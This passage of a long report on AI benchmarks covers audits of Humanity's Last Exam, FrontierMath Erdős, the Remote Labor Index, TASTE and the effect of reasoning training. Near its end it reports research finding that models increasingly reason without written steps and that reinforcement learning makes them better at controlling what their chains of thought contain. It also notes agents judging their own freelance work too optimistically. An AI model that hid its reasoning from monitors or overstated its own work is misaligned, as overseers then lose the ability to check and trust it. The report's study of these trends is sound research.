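They also had several experts review the biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question with at least one dissenting reviewer would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argued that a single reviewer can miss an old paper or a basic concept that confirms the answer. The number of dissenting reviewers required explains much of the difference between the two audits, but by the organisers' own count nearly a fifth of the answers in those subjects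 are still in doubt.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked the whole exam in early 2026. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models tried each question eight times. Staff reviewers made the final decision, accepting a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. When they thought a faulty question could be repaired, two independent teams proposed corrections, models suggested others, and staff experts chose among them.

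The auditors accepted 668 questions unchanged (27%), repaired 1,143 (46%) and left 689 as uncertain (28%). These figures make the exam look worse than it is. Many repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. The auditors also attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a question in history or engineering could be left as uncertain merely because nobody could settle it.

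The share of questions with a changed wording or answer can be worked out from the scores, because only those questions can move a model's total. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall, and dividing the second figure by the first gives a share of 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the last two. This suggests that Zhai and colleagues judged about a quarter of the text questions to have a fault that mattered for scoring.

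One of the repaired questions is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model in which a small model drafts the next words and the large model accepts or rejects each one. The question asked how often the large model accepts a draft when both models are the same. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100%, which follows from the mathematics of the method. The question did not make clear whether it meant real hardware, as its writer intended, or an ideal algorithm, as the auditors assumed. Other errors were clearer, such as a medical question whose answer attributed a complete palsy of the nerve that drives most eye movements to the wrong part of the brainstem.

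### Whether the corrections went too far

On the changed questions, every model scored much higher with the corrected answer key. The table compares scores on those questions with scores on the rest of the text questions. The scores on unchanged questions are calculated from the overall scores, assuming that 26% of the questions changed.

| Model | Unchanged questions | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
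|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The weaker models do far better on the corrected questions than on the unchanged ones, with Grok 4.1 Fast scoring 43% and 24% respectively. The filter may explain this, since an easy question could reach the exam only if something was wrong with it, and it became easy again once the auditors fixed it.

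The pattern could also mean that the auditors favoured the models' answers. Models flagged suspicious questions and proposed some of the corrections, and different models often make the same mistakes. If an expert accepted a model's wrong answer as the correction, other models that made the same mistake would gain a point. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers as supporting evidence and left the decisions to people, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They also had an interest in the results, because Alibaba develops the Qwen models. But Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points from the corrections, within the range of 7.8 to 11.5 for the other models, so there is no sign that the auditors favoured it.

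The corrections narrowed some gaps between models but did not change their order. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller version of the exam with vetted questions. The organisers launched HLE-Rolling, which they update regularly in response to reported errors, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and instead uses HLE-Diamond, a selection of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions that models answer without tools.

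### The highest attainable score

As with MMLU, the highest attainable score is 1 − e(1 − g), where e is the share of faulty questions and g is the chance that a correct answer to one of them matches the key. Zhai and colleagues' results put e at about 0.26. Scores on the changed questions give a rough guide to g. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 47.5% of them correctly by the new key but only 7.9% by the old one, so at most about a sixth of its correct answers also matched the old key. The same calculation gives two-fifths for Claude Opus 4.6. These values put the maximum between 78% and 84%. The organisers' estimate of 15.4% gives a similar maximum, about 85%, if every disputed answer is wrong and a perfect system never matches one.

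If a third of the 689 uncertain questions had keys that no correct answer would match, the maximum score would drop by about nine more points, to between 69% and 75%. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% makes the lower part of that range unlikely, unless the model gave some of the same wrong answers as the exam's key.

If the maximum is between 78% and 85%, Mythos Preview had reached about 76% to 83% of it with tools in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 87% to 95% of it in November. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, so at most about 11 points are probably left to gain, and perhaps only four. No system will reach 90%, the usual mark for a nearly solved test, by answering the original exam correctly, and a score in the low eighties could be close to perfect.

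## Later and slower cases: open problems, paid work and research judgment

Software can mark every test described so far by comparing answers with a key or running a fixed check, which may partly explain why scores rose so fast. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

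Their argument is about forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Most evaluations behind those forecasts use tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems have improved rapidly on them. Research is mostly open-ended, so high scores on such tasks may be weak evidence of research ability. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out research and write papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the improvement is uneven.

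The earlier tests can't settle this, because all of their answers can be checked. Of three later tests, one uses a proof checker to judge answers, one uses paid human reviewers, and one relies on researchers' opinions.

### FrontierMath Erdős: problems nobody had solved

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026 with 68 conjectures that were still open in August. They come from the hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who catalogues these questions online, picked those he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were unsolved. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

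The original FrontierMath checks only a final answer, which a model can sometimes reach without a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires the model to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program verifies every step and accepts a proof only of the exact statement set. A model gets one attempt per problem, with 72 hours, $300 of computation and no internet, though it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

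Erdős posed the first problem on the list in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n members must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no by constructing sets whose largest number is below any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

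That solution did not count towards the model's score, because the 1931 problem had cost $405 to solve and Epoch AI counted only solutions that had needed $300 or less. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI metered its spending at the rates of an older, cheaper model, and the attempts ran to well over $500. When Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and applied the $300 limit, GPT-6 Astra was left with two problems out of 68, or 3%. The other four models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath that same month.

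Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with bigger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a new total of five problems solved, for more than $220,000 of computation. The model solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the problems it never solved, about three each. A problem that it could solve a third of the time would have a 30% chance of going unsolved in three attempts, so the model could probably solve more than five.

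The count then rose quickly. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre in total.

A quarter of the problems on Epoch AI's list were solved in two months, but this share is not a benchmark score because the outside solvers were not held to $300 or to one attempt. The list also includes solutions from Epoch AI's own official runs, so no model had scored above 25% by that date, unless the hand-kept list was missing some. Adamczewski and Bloom call for more systematic work on how the number of solutions increases with spending. At launch, a $20,000 run had produced two solutions, so the expected price was about $10,000 each.

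The scores are low because the problems are hard, but also because the proofs must be written in Lean. A model may find a correct argument and then use up its budget while writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code went into proving a deep result that human readers could look up.

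Progress may also come in jumps, because the problems overlap. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and one new idea could conceivably settle several. Three more concern the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is five, six or seven, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single proof would add more than four percentage points to a score.

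### The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Its 240 projects are real commissions from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. One project requires a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold.

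According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Three reviewers vote on each project, and Scale Labs reports a 94.4% agreement rate. Agreement can be high simply because almost every project fails. Two reviewers who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Epoch AI, which grades other organisations' benchmarks, tags this one "Not enough info" in its entry *Remote Labor Index*.

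The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The table gives the main results since then, with project counts calculated from the percentages.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

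Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, the figure Clark (2026) gives for July 2026 in the newsletter *Import AI 464*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. Its final score of 15.8% is consistent with three successes among those 22.

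Better models explain only part of the sixfold rise in nine months. The agents at launch could spend up to $30 per project. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limits are $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Each agent also got up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center found that this review improved the results but published no scores for the same model with and without it, so the models' share of the gain is unknown.

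The costs are still high compared with freelancers' fees. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, while the average freelancer's fee was $633. The actual cost was lower because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. But a client would also have to identify the one in six deliveries that were good enough to use.

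AI also has trouble judging the work. The Center built an automated judge and set its threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier systems, which had passed about 3% of the time. On two newer systems, the judge's pass rates were much higher than the human reviewers': 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the newer ones' pass rates by a factor of two to three.

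In one architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. A reviewer can discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and operating such programs is one of the things agents do worst.

The Center found that the agents' success rate stayed flat, or rose slightly, as the hours a professional had needed went up. Models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. At launch, Scale Labs attributed 45.6% of the failures to poor quality, 35.7% to incomplete work and 17.6% to technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Some projects failed in more than one way.

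### Work with checks, and work without a clear brief

Two other tests of professional work help separate the effect of checking from the effect of difficulty. *Agents' Last Exam* has long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best pass rate in autumn 2026, at 45.9%. Its average score was 77.4%, so it probably completed much of the work on many tasks it failed. The top five systems, from four companies, were within about four points of one another.

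The second test is Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs. Its staff gave six models 11 of their regular tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The models had to find the relevant context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two newest flagships and four other models, and none met the employee standard.

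Eleven tasks from one office are a small sample, and the people marking them were judging systems that could replace them. Still, the design covers something that the Remote Labor Index leaves out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the Index's freelance projects are well defined and largely self-contained. An agent that did all of them well would be useful, but it might still be unable to do a whole job, because much of a job is finding out what needs doing. The Index also excludes projects that involve dealing directly with a client.

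### TASTE: choosing the better research proposal

TASTE, released on 28 August 2026, tests the most open-ended skill of these benchmarks in the simplest format. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and says which is better, so random guessing scores 50%. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to measure a skill that automated safety research would need. Nobody can score this skill against known results, because the proposed work has not been done.

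Experienced researchers' preferences serve as the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each group of them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments made after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and put human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

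Claude Fable 5 did best, answering 55 of 92 pairs correctly (60%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and if twenty models had all been guessing, the best of them would have done so about half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 can do the task at all. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on other tests, scored near chance.

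Baig and colleagues give a margin of error of roughly ten points either way for each model, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is best. But the test is large enough to rule out human-level judgment in the models that scored near chance, because a model that matched researchers 77% of the time would almost never score 50% on 92 pairs.

A perfect judge would score above 77%, the rate at which two researchers agree. If every researcher independently picks the better proposal with the same probability, that probability must be about 87% to produce 77% agreement. A judge who was always right would then match the labels about 87% of the time. The labels are probably more accurate than that, because Baig and colleagues kept only confident ones.

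Some of the models' trouble may be specific to the test. Fable 5 got 51 (69%) of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. This habit can push a score below chance, and developers could perhaps train it away.

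A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* thought that both the researchers and the models had too few resources. The commenter roughly estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might help the models, but it could also change the labels they are scored against.

### Do checkable tasks explain the difference?

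A benchmark can have a reliable way to check answers and still be hard for models. FrontierMath Erdős has the strictest check of any benchmark here, and four of the first five models scored zero. *Agents' Last Exam* has verifiable outcomes, and its best system still fails more than half the tasks. Reliable checks do seem to allow fast progress once models can solve some of the tasks. The number of solved Erdős problems, for example, reached 17 within two months. Epoch AI reports a similar rise on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, where the rules determine who wins. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty.

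Scores can also rise quickly on benchmarks graded by people. The Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. The score on SWE-bench, which uses hidden tests for grading, rose from 2% to 20% in its first ten months. Better harnesses accounted for part of both gains. Within two years it was clear that SWE-bench's low early scores were not a sign of lasting difficulty, and the Remote Labor Index's low automation rate is no more reliable a sign.

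Kapoor and colleagues could reply that a freelance brief that comes with a finished professional example is not truly open-ended. That is fair, and it is close to Brand and Burnham's objection. It also means that checkability is a matter of degree, and that the argument becomes hard to test if every task on which models improve is afterwards counted as checkable. Many of the failures on the Index don't fit the argument well either. A truncated video or an empty file is easy to detect, so on those projects the models lacked competence with the tools.

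The argument is strongest on judgment. The automated judge of freelance work passed two to three times as many projects from new models as it should have, models do little better than chance at choosing between research proposals, and reviewers turned down papers that agents considered finished. These failures may have a common cause. The refinement loops that did well on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 worked because the puzzle or game showed the system when it was wrong. Without such outside feedback, a system has to rely on its own opinion of its work, and the Center for AI Safety found that its agents were usually too optimistic about theirs. Adding a critic helped even though AI judges are unreliable, so developers can probably reduce the problem.

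Whether the gap is growing is harder to say, because there are few repeated scores on open-ended work. Scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising, but Baig and colleagues' TASTE scores are a single set with wide margins of error, and Kapoor and colleagues have published only the first results from evaluations they plan to repeat regularly with newer models. Percentages on different tests also don't share a scale, so we can't tell from a rise from 3% to 16% on one test and from 38% to 88% on another which ability improved more.

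## What reasoning models contributed

Problems with checkable answers are easy to mark, and developers can also train on them by having a model attempt thousands and reinforcing whatever led to right answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained this way, and most of the steepest rises in benchmark scores came after its release. But base models, harnesses and training for long software tasks improved over the same two years, so the dates alone can't show how much of the rise came from reasoning.

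### How reasoning training works

A language model starts as a base model, which its developer pretrains to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of "I really like", after which a good model gives "chocolate" a high probability. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens, and lower is better. A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% would have a loss of (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04.

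A model usually spends about the same amount of computation on every token, which limits how much work it can do if it has to answer a hard question immediately. It can do more by first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The model reads each step before writing the next, so it can build on earlier results and spend more computation on harder problems. GPT-4o could also write a chain of thought, but it had not been trained to continue one for thousands of tokens.

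Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI described o1's training only in outline, reporting that the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when stuck.

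The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller training recipe in its January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. The method compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for attempts at the same problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. DeepSeek then scales these numbers by how much the rewards vary. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, so a problem is useful for training only if the model sometimes solves it.

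DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, from a base model without examples of good reasoning, and rewarded it for a correct final answer and a required layout. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of reasoning grew longer without any instruction to do so. Under this reward, a chain with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one, which may be one reason models took unproved shortcuts on FrontierMath.

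After training, a developer can still improve a model's answers by using more computation, either letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning or sampling many chains and choosing one. How much sampling helps depends on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a reliable check exists, ten attempts solve the problem 65% of the time and forty attempts 99%. Without a check, the best option is often to choose the most common answer, but if the same wrong answer appears in 30% of attempts, voting will almost certainly fail.

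OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model could submit 50 programs per problem, and it scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the submissions using public test cases, tests that the model had written and a learned score. Submitting at random would have earned 156, so selection added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

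### GPT-4o, o1 and o3

The table compares OpenAI's last main model before reasoning training with its first two full reasoning models.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.3% | 73.2% | 84.1% | Vals AI, one method throughout |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 48.9% | 71.7% (preview) | OpenAI's published scores; GPT-4o with the Agentless harness |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 5% | about 31% | 53% | ARC Prize; o1 and o3 at medium effort |
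| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | under 2% | under 2% (o1-preview) | about 10% | Epoch AI, with Python |

From GPT-4o to o3, scores rose 34 points on GPQA, 38 on SWE-bench Verified, 48 on ARC-AGI-1 and roughly 8 to 10 on FrontierMath. A fairer measure is the share of GPT-4o's failures that became successes, which is 68% on GPQA, 58% on SWE-bench Verified, 51% on ARC-AGI-1 and under 10% on FrontierMath. On GPQA, o1 had already solved 46% of the problems GPT-4o failed. Slightly more than half of the gain on ARC-AGI-1 came with o1, while most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath came with o3.

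GPQA gives the clearest comparison of the four rows, because the models answered in text with no harness to improve. But OpenAI's report does not identify the base model behind o1, so some of the gain could come from better pretraining. SWE-bench gives the weakest comparison, because the harness may have changed along with the model. The ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath results depend heavily on which version of o3 is used. The December 2024 preview, which had more computation and some training on public ARC puzzles, scored far higher on both.

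o1 also gained unevenly across subjects. On MATH, a set of competition problems, OpenAI reported a rise from 60.3% to 94.8%, and on AIME from 9.3% to 74.4%. On MMLU the score rose by only 2.8 points, from 88.0%, and in GPQA's biology questions by 7.6. Written steps help most when the answer follows from facts the model already has. They can't supply a fact it never learned.

ARC Prize tested the new models with the harness it had used for GPT-4o and asked what explained the "massive difference" between o1's exam results and its modest score on the coloured-grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* later answered that reasoning systems can reliably automate a field if the pretraining data covers it well enough and the task gives verifiable feedback. In late 2024, contest mathematics met both conditions far better than the puzzles did.

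### Comparisons that change fewer things

The causes are easier to separate in other developers' releases than in OpenAI's. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chat model, V3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could answer with or without extended thinking. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from the same month, was a much larger model without long reasoning. The three developers published the scores below.

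| What changed | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training on the same base (DeepSeek-V3 to R1) | 59.1% to 71.5% | 39.2% to 79.8% | 42.0% to 49.2% |
| Thinking switched on (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 68.0% to 78.2% | 23.3% to 61.3% | – |
| Larger pretraining (GPT-4o to GPT-4.5) | 53.6% to 71.4% | 9.3% to 36.7% | 30.7% to 38.0% |
| Newer model, thinking off (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7) | 65.0% to 68.0% | 16.0% to 23.3% | 49.0% to 62.3% |

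Reasoning training cut DeepSeek-V3's failure rate by 67% on AIME, 30% on GPQA and 12% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain on SWE-bench Verified to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, because running a project's tests takes so long.

On GPQA, scaling up pretraining worked about as well as reasoning training. GPT-4.5 made 38% fewer errors than GPT-4o and scored 71.4%, slightly above the PhDs OpenAI recruited, who scored just under 70%. Without reasoning models, a language model would probably still have passed that baseline by February 2025, about five months after o1 did. Reasoning was far cheaper, though. In the same OpenAI comparison, the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 79.7% on GPQA and 87.3% on AIME.

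Coding scores rose even without extended thinking. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in science and mathematics, but it gained 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic said it had shifted its training away from competition problems and towards the work that businesses give to models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no extended thinking, had already matched o1 on SWE-bench Verified, at 49.0% against 48.9%.

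Thinking did help with software later. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 scores 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified with thinking and 52.8% without it, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o. Half of the 44-point gain over GPT-4o therefore remains without thinking. This split is rough because GPT-5 sends some requests to a quick model and others to one that thinks for longer, so turning thinking on changes more than the time spent.

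### What extra computation buys from the same model

If long reasoning explained everything, a fixed model given more computation should keep climbing. It does climb, slowly.

| Model and test | Extra computation | Score | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME 2024 | 64 answers, majority vote | 74.4% to 83.3% | 1.5 |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 1,000 answers, ranked by a learned score | 74.4% to 92.7% | 1.8 |
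| o1, GPQA Diamond | 64 answers, majority vote | 77.3% to 78.0% | 0.1 |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 172 times the computation | 75.7% to 87.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, FrontierMath | Ten times the token limit | 25% to 29% | 1.2 |

At 1.5 points per doubling of computation, the 27-point gain that OpenAI reported from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA would take 18 doublings, or about 260,000 times the computation. So o1 could not have reached its score just by sampling a model without reasoning training more often, and the training must have changed how the model used its thinking time. Claude 3.7's 38-point gain on AIME suggests that the first stretch of thinking adds much more than later doublings, and scores near the maximum have less room to rise.

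Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts barely improved o1's score on GPQA because its mistakes there were consistent. A model that lacks a fact tends to give the same wrong answer in most attempts. On AIME, more of the mistakes were slips, so the correct answer could still be the most common one.

More elaborate ways of using computation can do better. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes an agent system that solved 23 of FrontierMath's 48 private Tier 4 problems in May 2026, a record 48%, before Epoch AI corrected the test. Epoch AI's staff typed in the problems, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the work on them. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved and missed two that others had. Its developers acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than earlier entries. Only about 30 of the 48 problems were sound, so it may have had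 little left to gain.

### How much came from larger pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. On that view, reasoning training is one way to draw on intelligence the base model already has.

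The numbers he published complicate this for 2023 to 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, therefore fell by 2% a year and then by 14% a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differ on this measure. He concludes that, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

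The two readings are compatible. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Scores can therefore rise while the base model hardly changes, as developers get better at later training and building harnesses. Epoch AI found the same thing by looking at training computation. GPT-5 took less of it than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling later training, which had been a small share of the total and so could grow quickly.

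The flat stretch of the curve is limited evidence. It covers one company, and the test text is a small sample of code from OpenAI's own projects, which may not reflect a gain in chemistry. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published numbers may not correct for that. GPT-4.5's GPQA score shows that a larger model could still gain a lot. Anthropic published its own curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan notes there that the measure is independent of reinforcement learning, so it can show how little the base models improved but not how much the later training added.

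From early 2026, the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning can no longer be separated in this way. Pretraining sped up while reinforcement learning continued to grow, and OpenAI credits both for GPT-6 Astra. The last stages of progress on FrontierMath Tier 4 and nearly all of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came in this period.

### Hard problems without written steps

By late 2026 the strongest models had much less need to write out long chains of reasoning, the usual explanation for why reasoning models do better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave models mathematics problems to answer with no written working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had got no further than problems that would take about six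 minutes. AIME allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each, so a typical question was beyond the earlier models' limit and well within GPT-6 Astra's. AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that some of the trends it tracks moved faster than anticipated.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that base models with lower loss reason better without a written chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also help. Reinforcement learning instead made models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers more evidence linking lower loss to better unwritten reasoning. It also cites a news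 report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which can pass each token through the same layers several times. If so, the model may be doing extra steps before it writes anything, and an answer without visible reasoning may still have taken a lot of computation.

These findings change the account of 2026 more than that of 2024. When o1 appeared, the gains clearly came from long written chains of thought, as Claude 3.7's scores with thinking on and off confirm. Since then, models have come to do some of that reasoning internally, apparently because of pretraining. Switching thinking off is therefore a poorer control than it was, because the model may still be reasoning.

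### Which scores reasoning models explain

Reasoning models contributed most clearly in mathematics. On AIME, reasoning training and thinking time each raised scores by about 40 points with the same base model. Every model that scored 10% or more on FrontierMath is a reasoning model, but o1-preview scored under 2%, so the first round of reasoning training was not enough. Later models needed more reasoning training, more computation per problem and, in 2026, better base models.

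Reasoning models affected when science benchmarks were solved more than whether they would be. They raised GPQA scores from the mid-50s to the high 70s in one step and passed the PhD baseline early, but GPT-4.5 shows that larger non-reasoning models were also moving toward those scores, at greater expense.

Progress on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles came from computation at test time, and written reasoning was one of several ways to use it. Test-time training had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-1 a few weeks before OpenAI announced o3, and program search with GPT-4o had come close to that score. The evidence that reasoning models contributed is stronger for ARC-AGI-2, because language models without extended reasoning scored 0% on it.

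Gains in software repair had at least two other causes, better harnesses and better agent training. Better harnesses alone raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite about tenfold, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet reached 49% and 62% on SWE-bench Verified without extended thinking. The best guess from GPT-5's scores is that thinking accounts for about half of the rise from GPT-4o. The training behind the other half may also have used reinforcement learning, with a project's tests as the check, so reasoning models and better agent training may overlap in method even when the model doesn't produce a long chain of thought. Strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee strength in software engineering either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind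 Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Reasoning contributed least to progress on the games in ARC-AGI-3. The reasoning models of March 2026 scored under 1%, and memory later mattered more than longer thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when OpenAI let it keep more of its earlier reasoning and moves. GPT-6 Astra, which had similar memory, did almost as well at the lowest reasoning effort as at the highest.

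## What the designers predicted and what happened

Most of these tests came out before OpenAI announced o1 or within about six months after, so their designers had little experience with reasoning models when they guessed how long a test would last. Only a few of their predictions gave a score and a date, which make a prediction easy to judge. Others gave a rough length of time, and the best-known statements are names and slogans with no time limit.

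### Names and slogans

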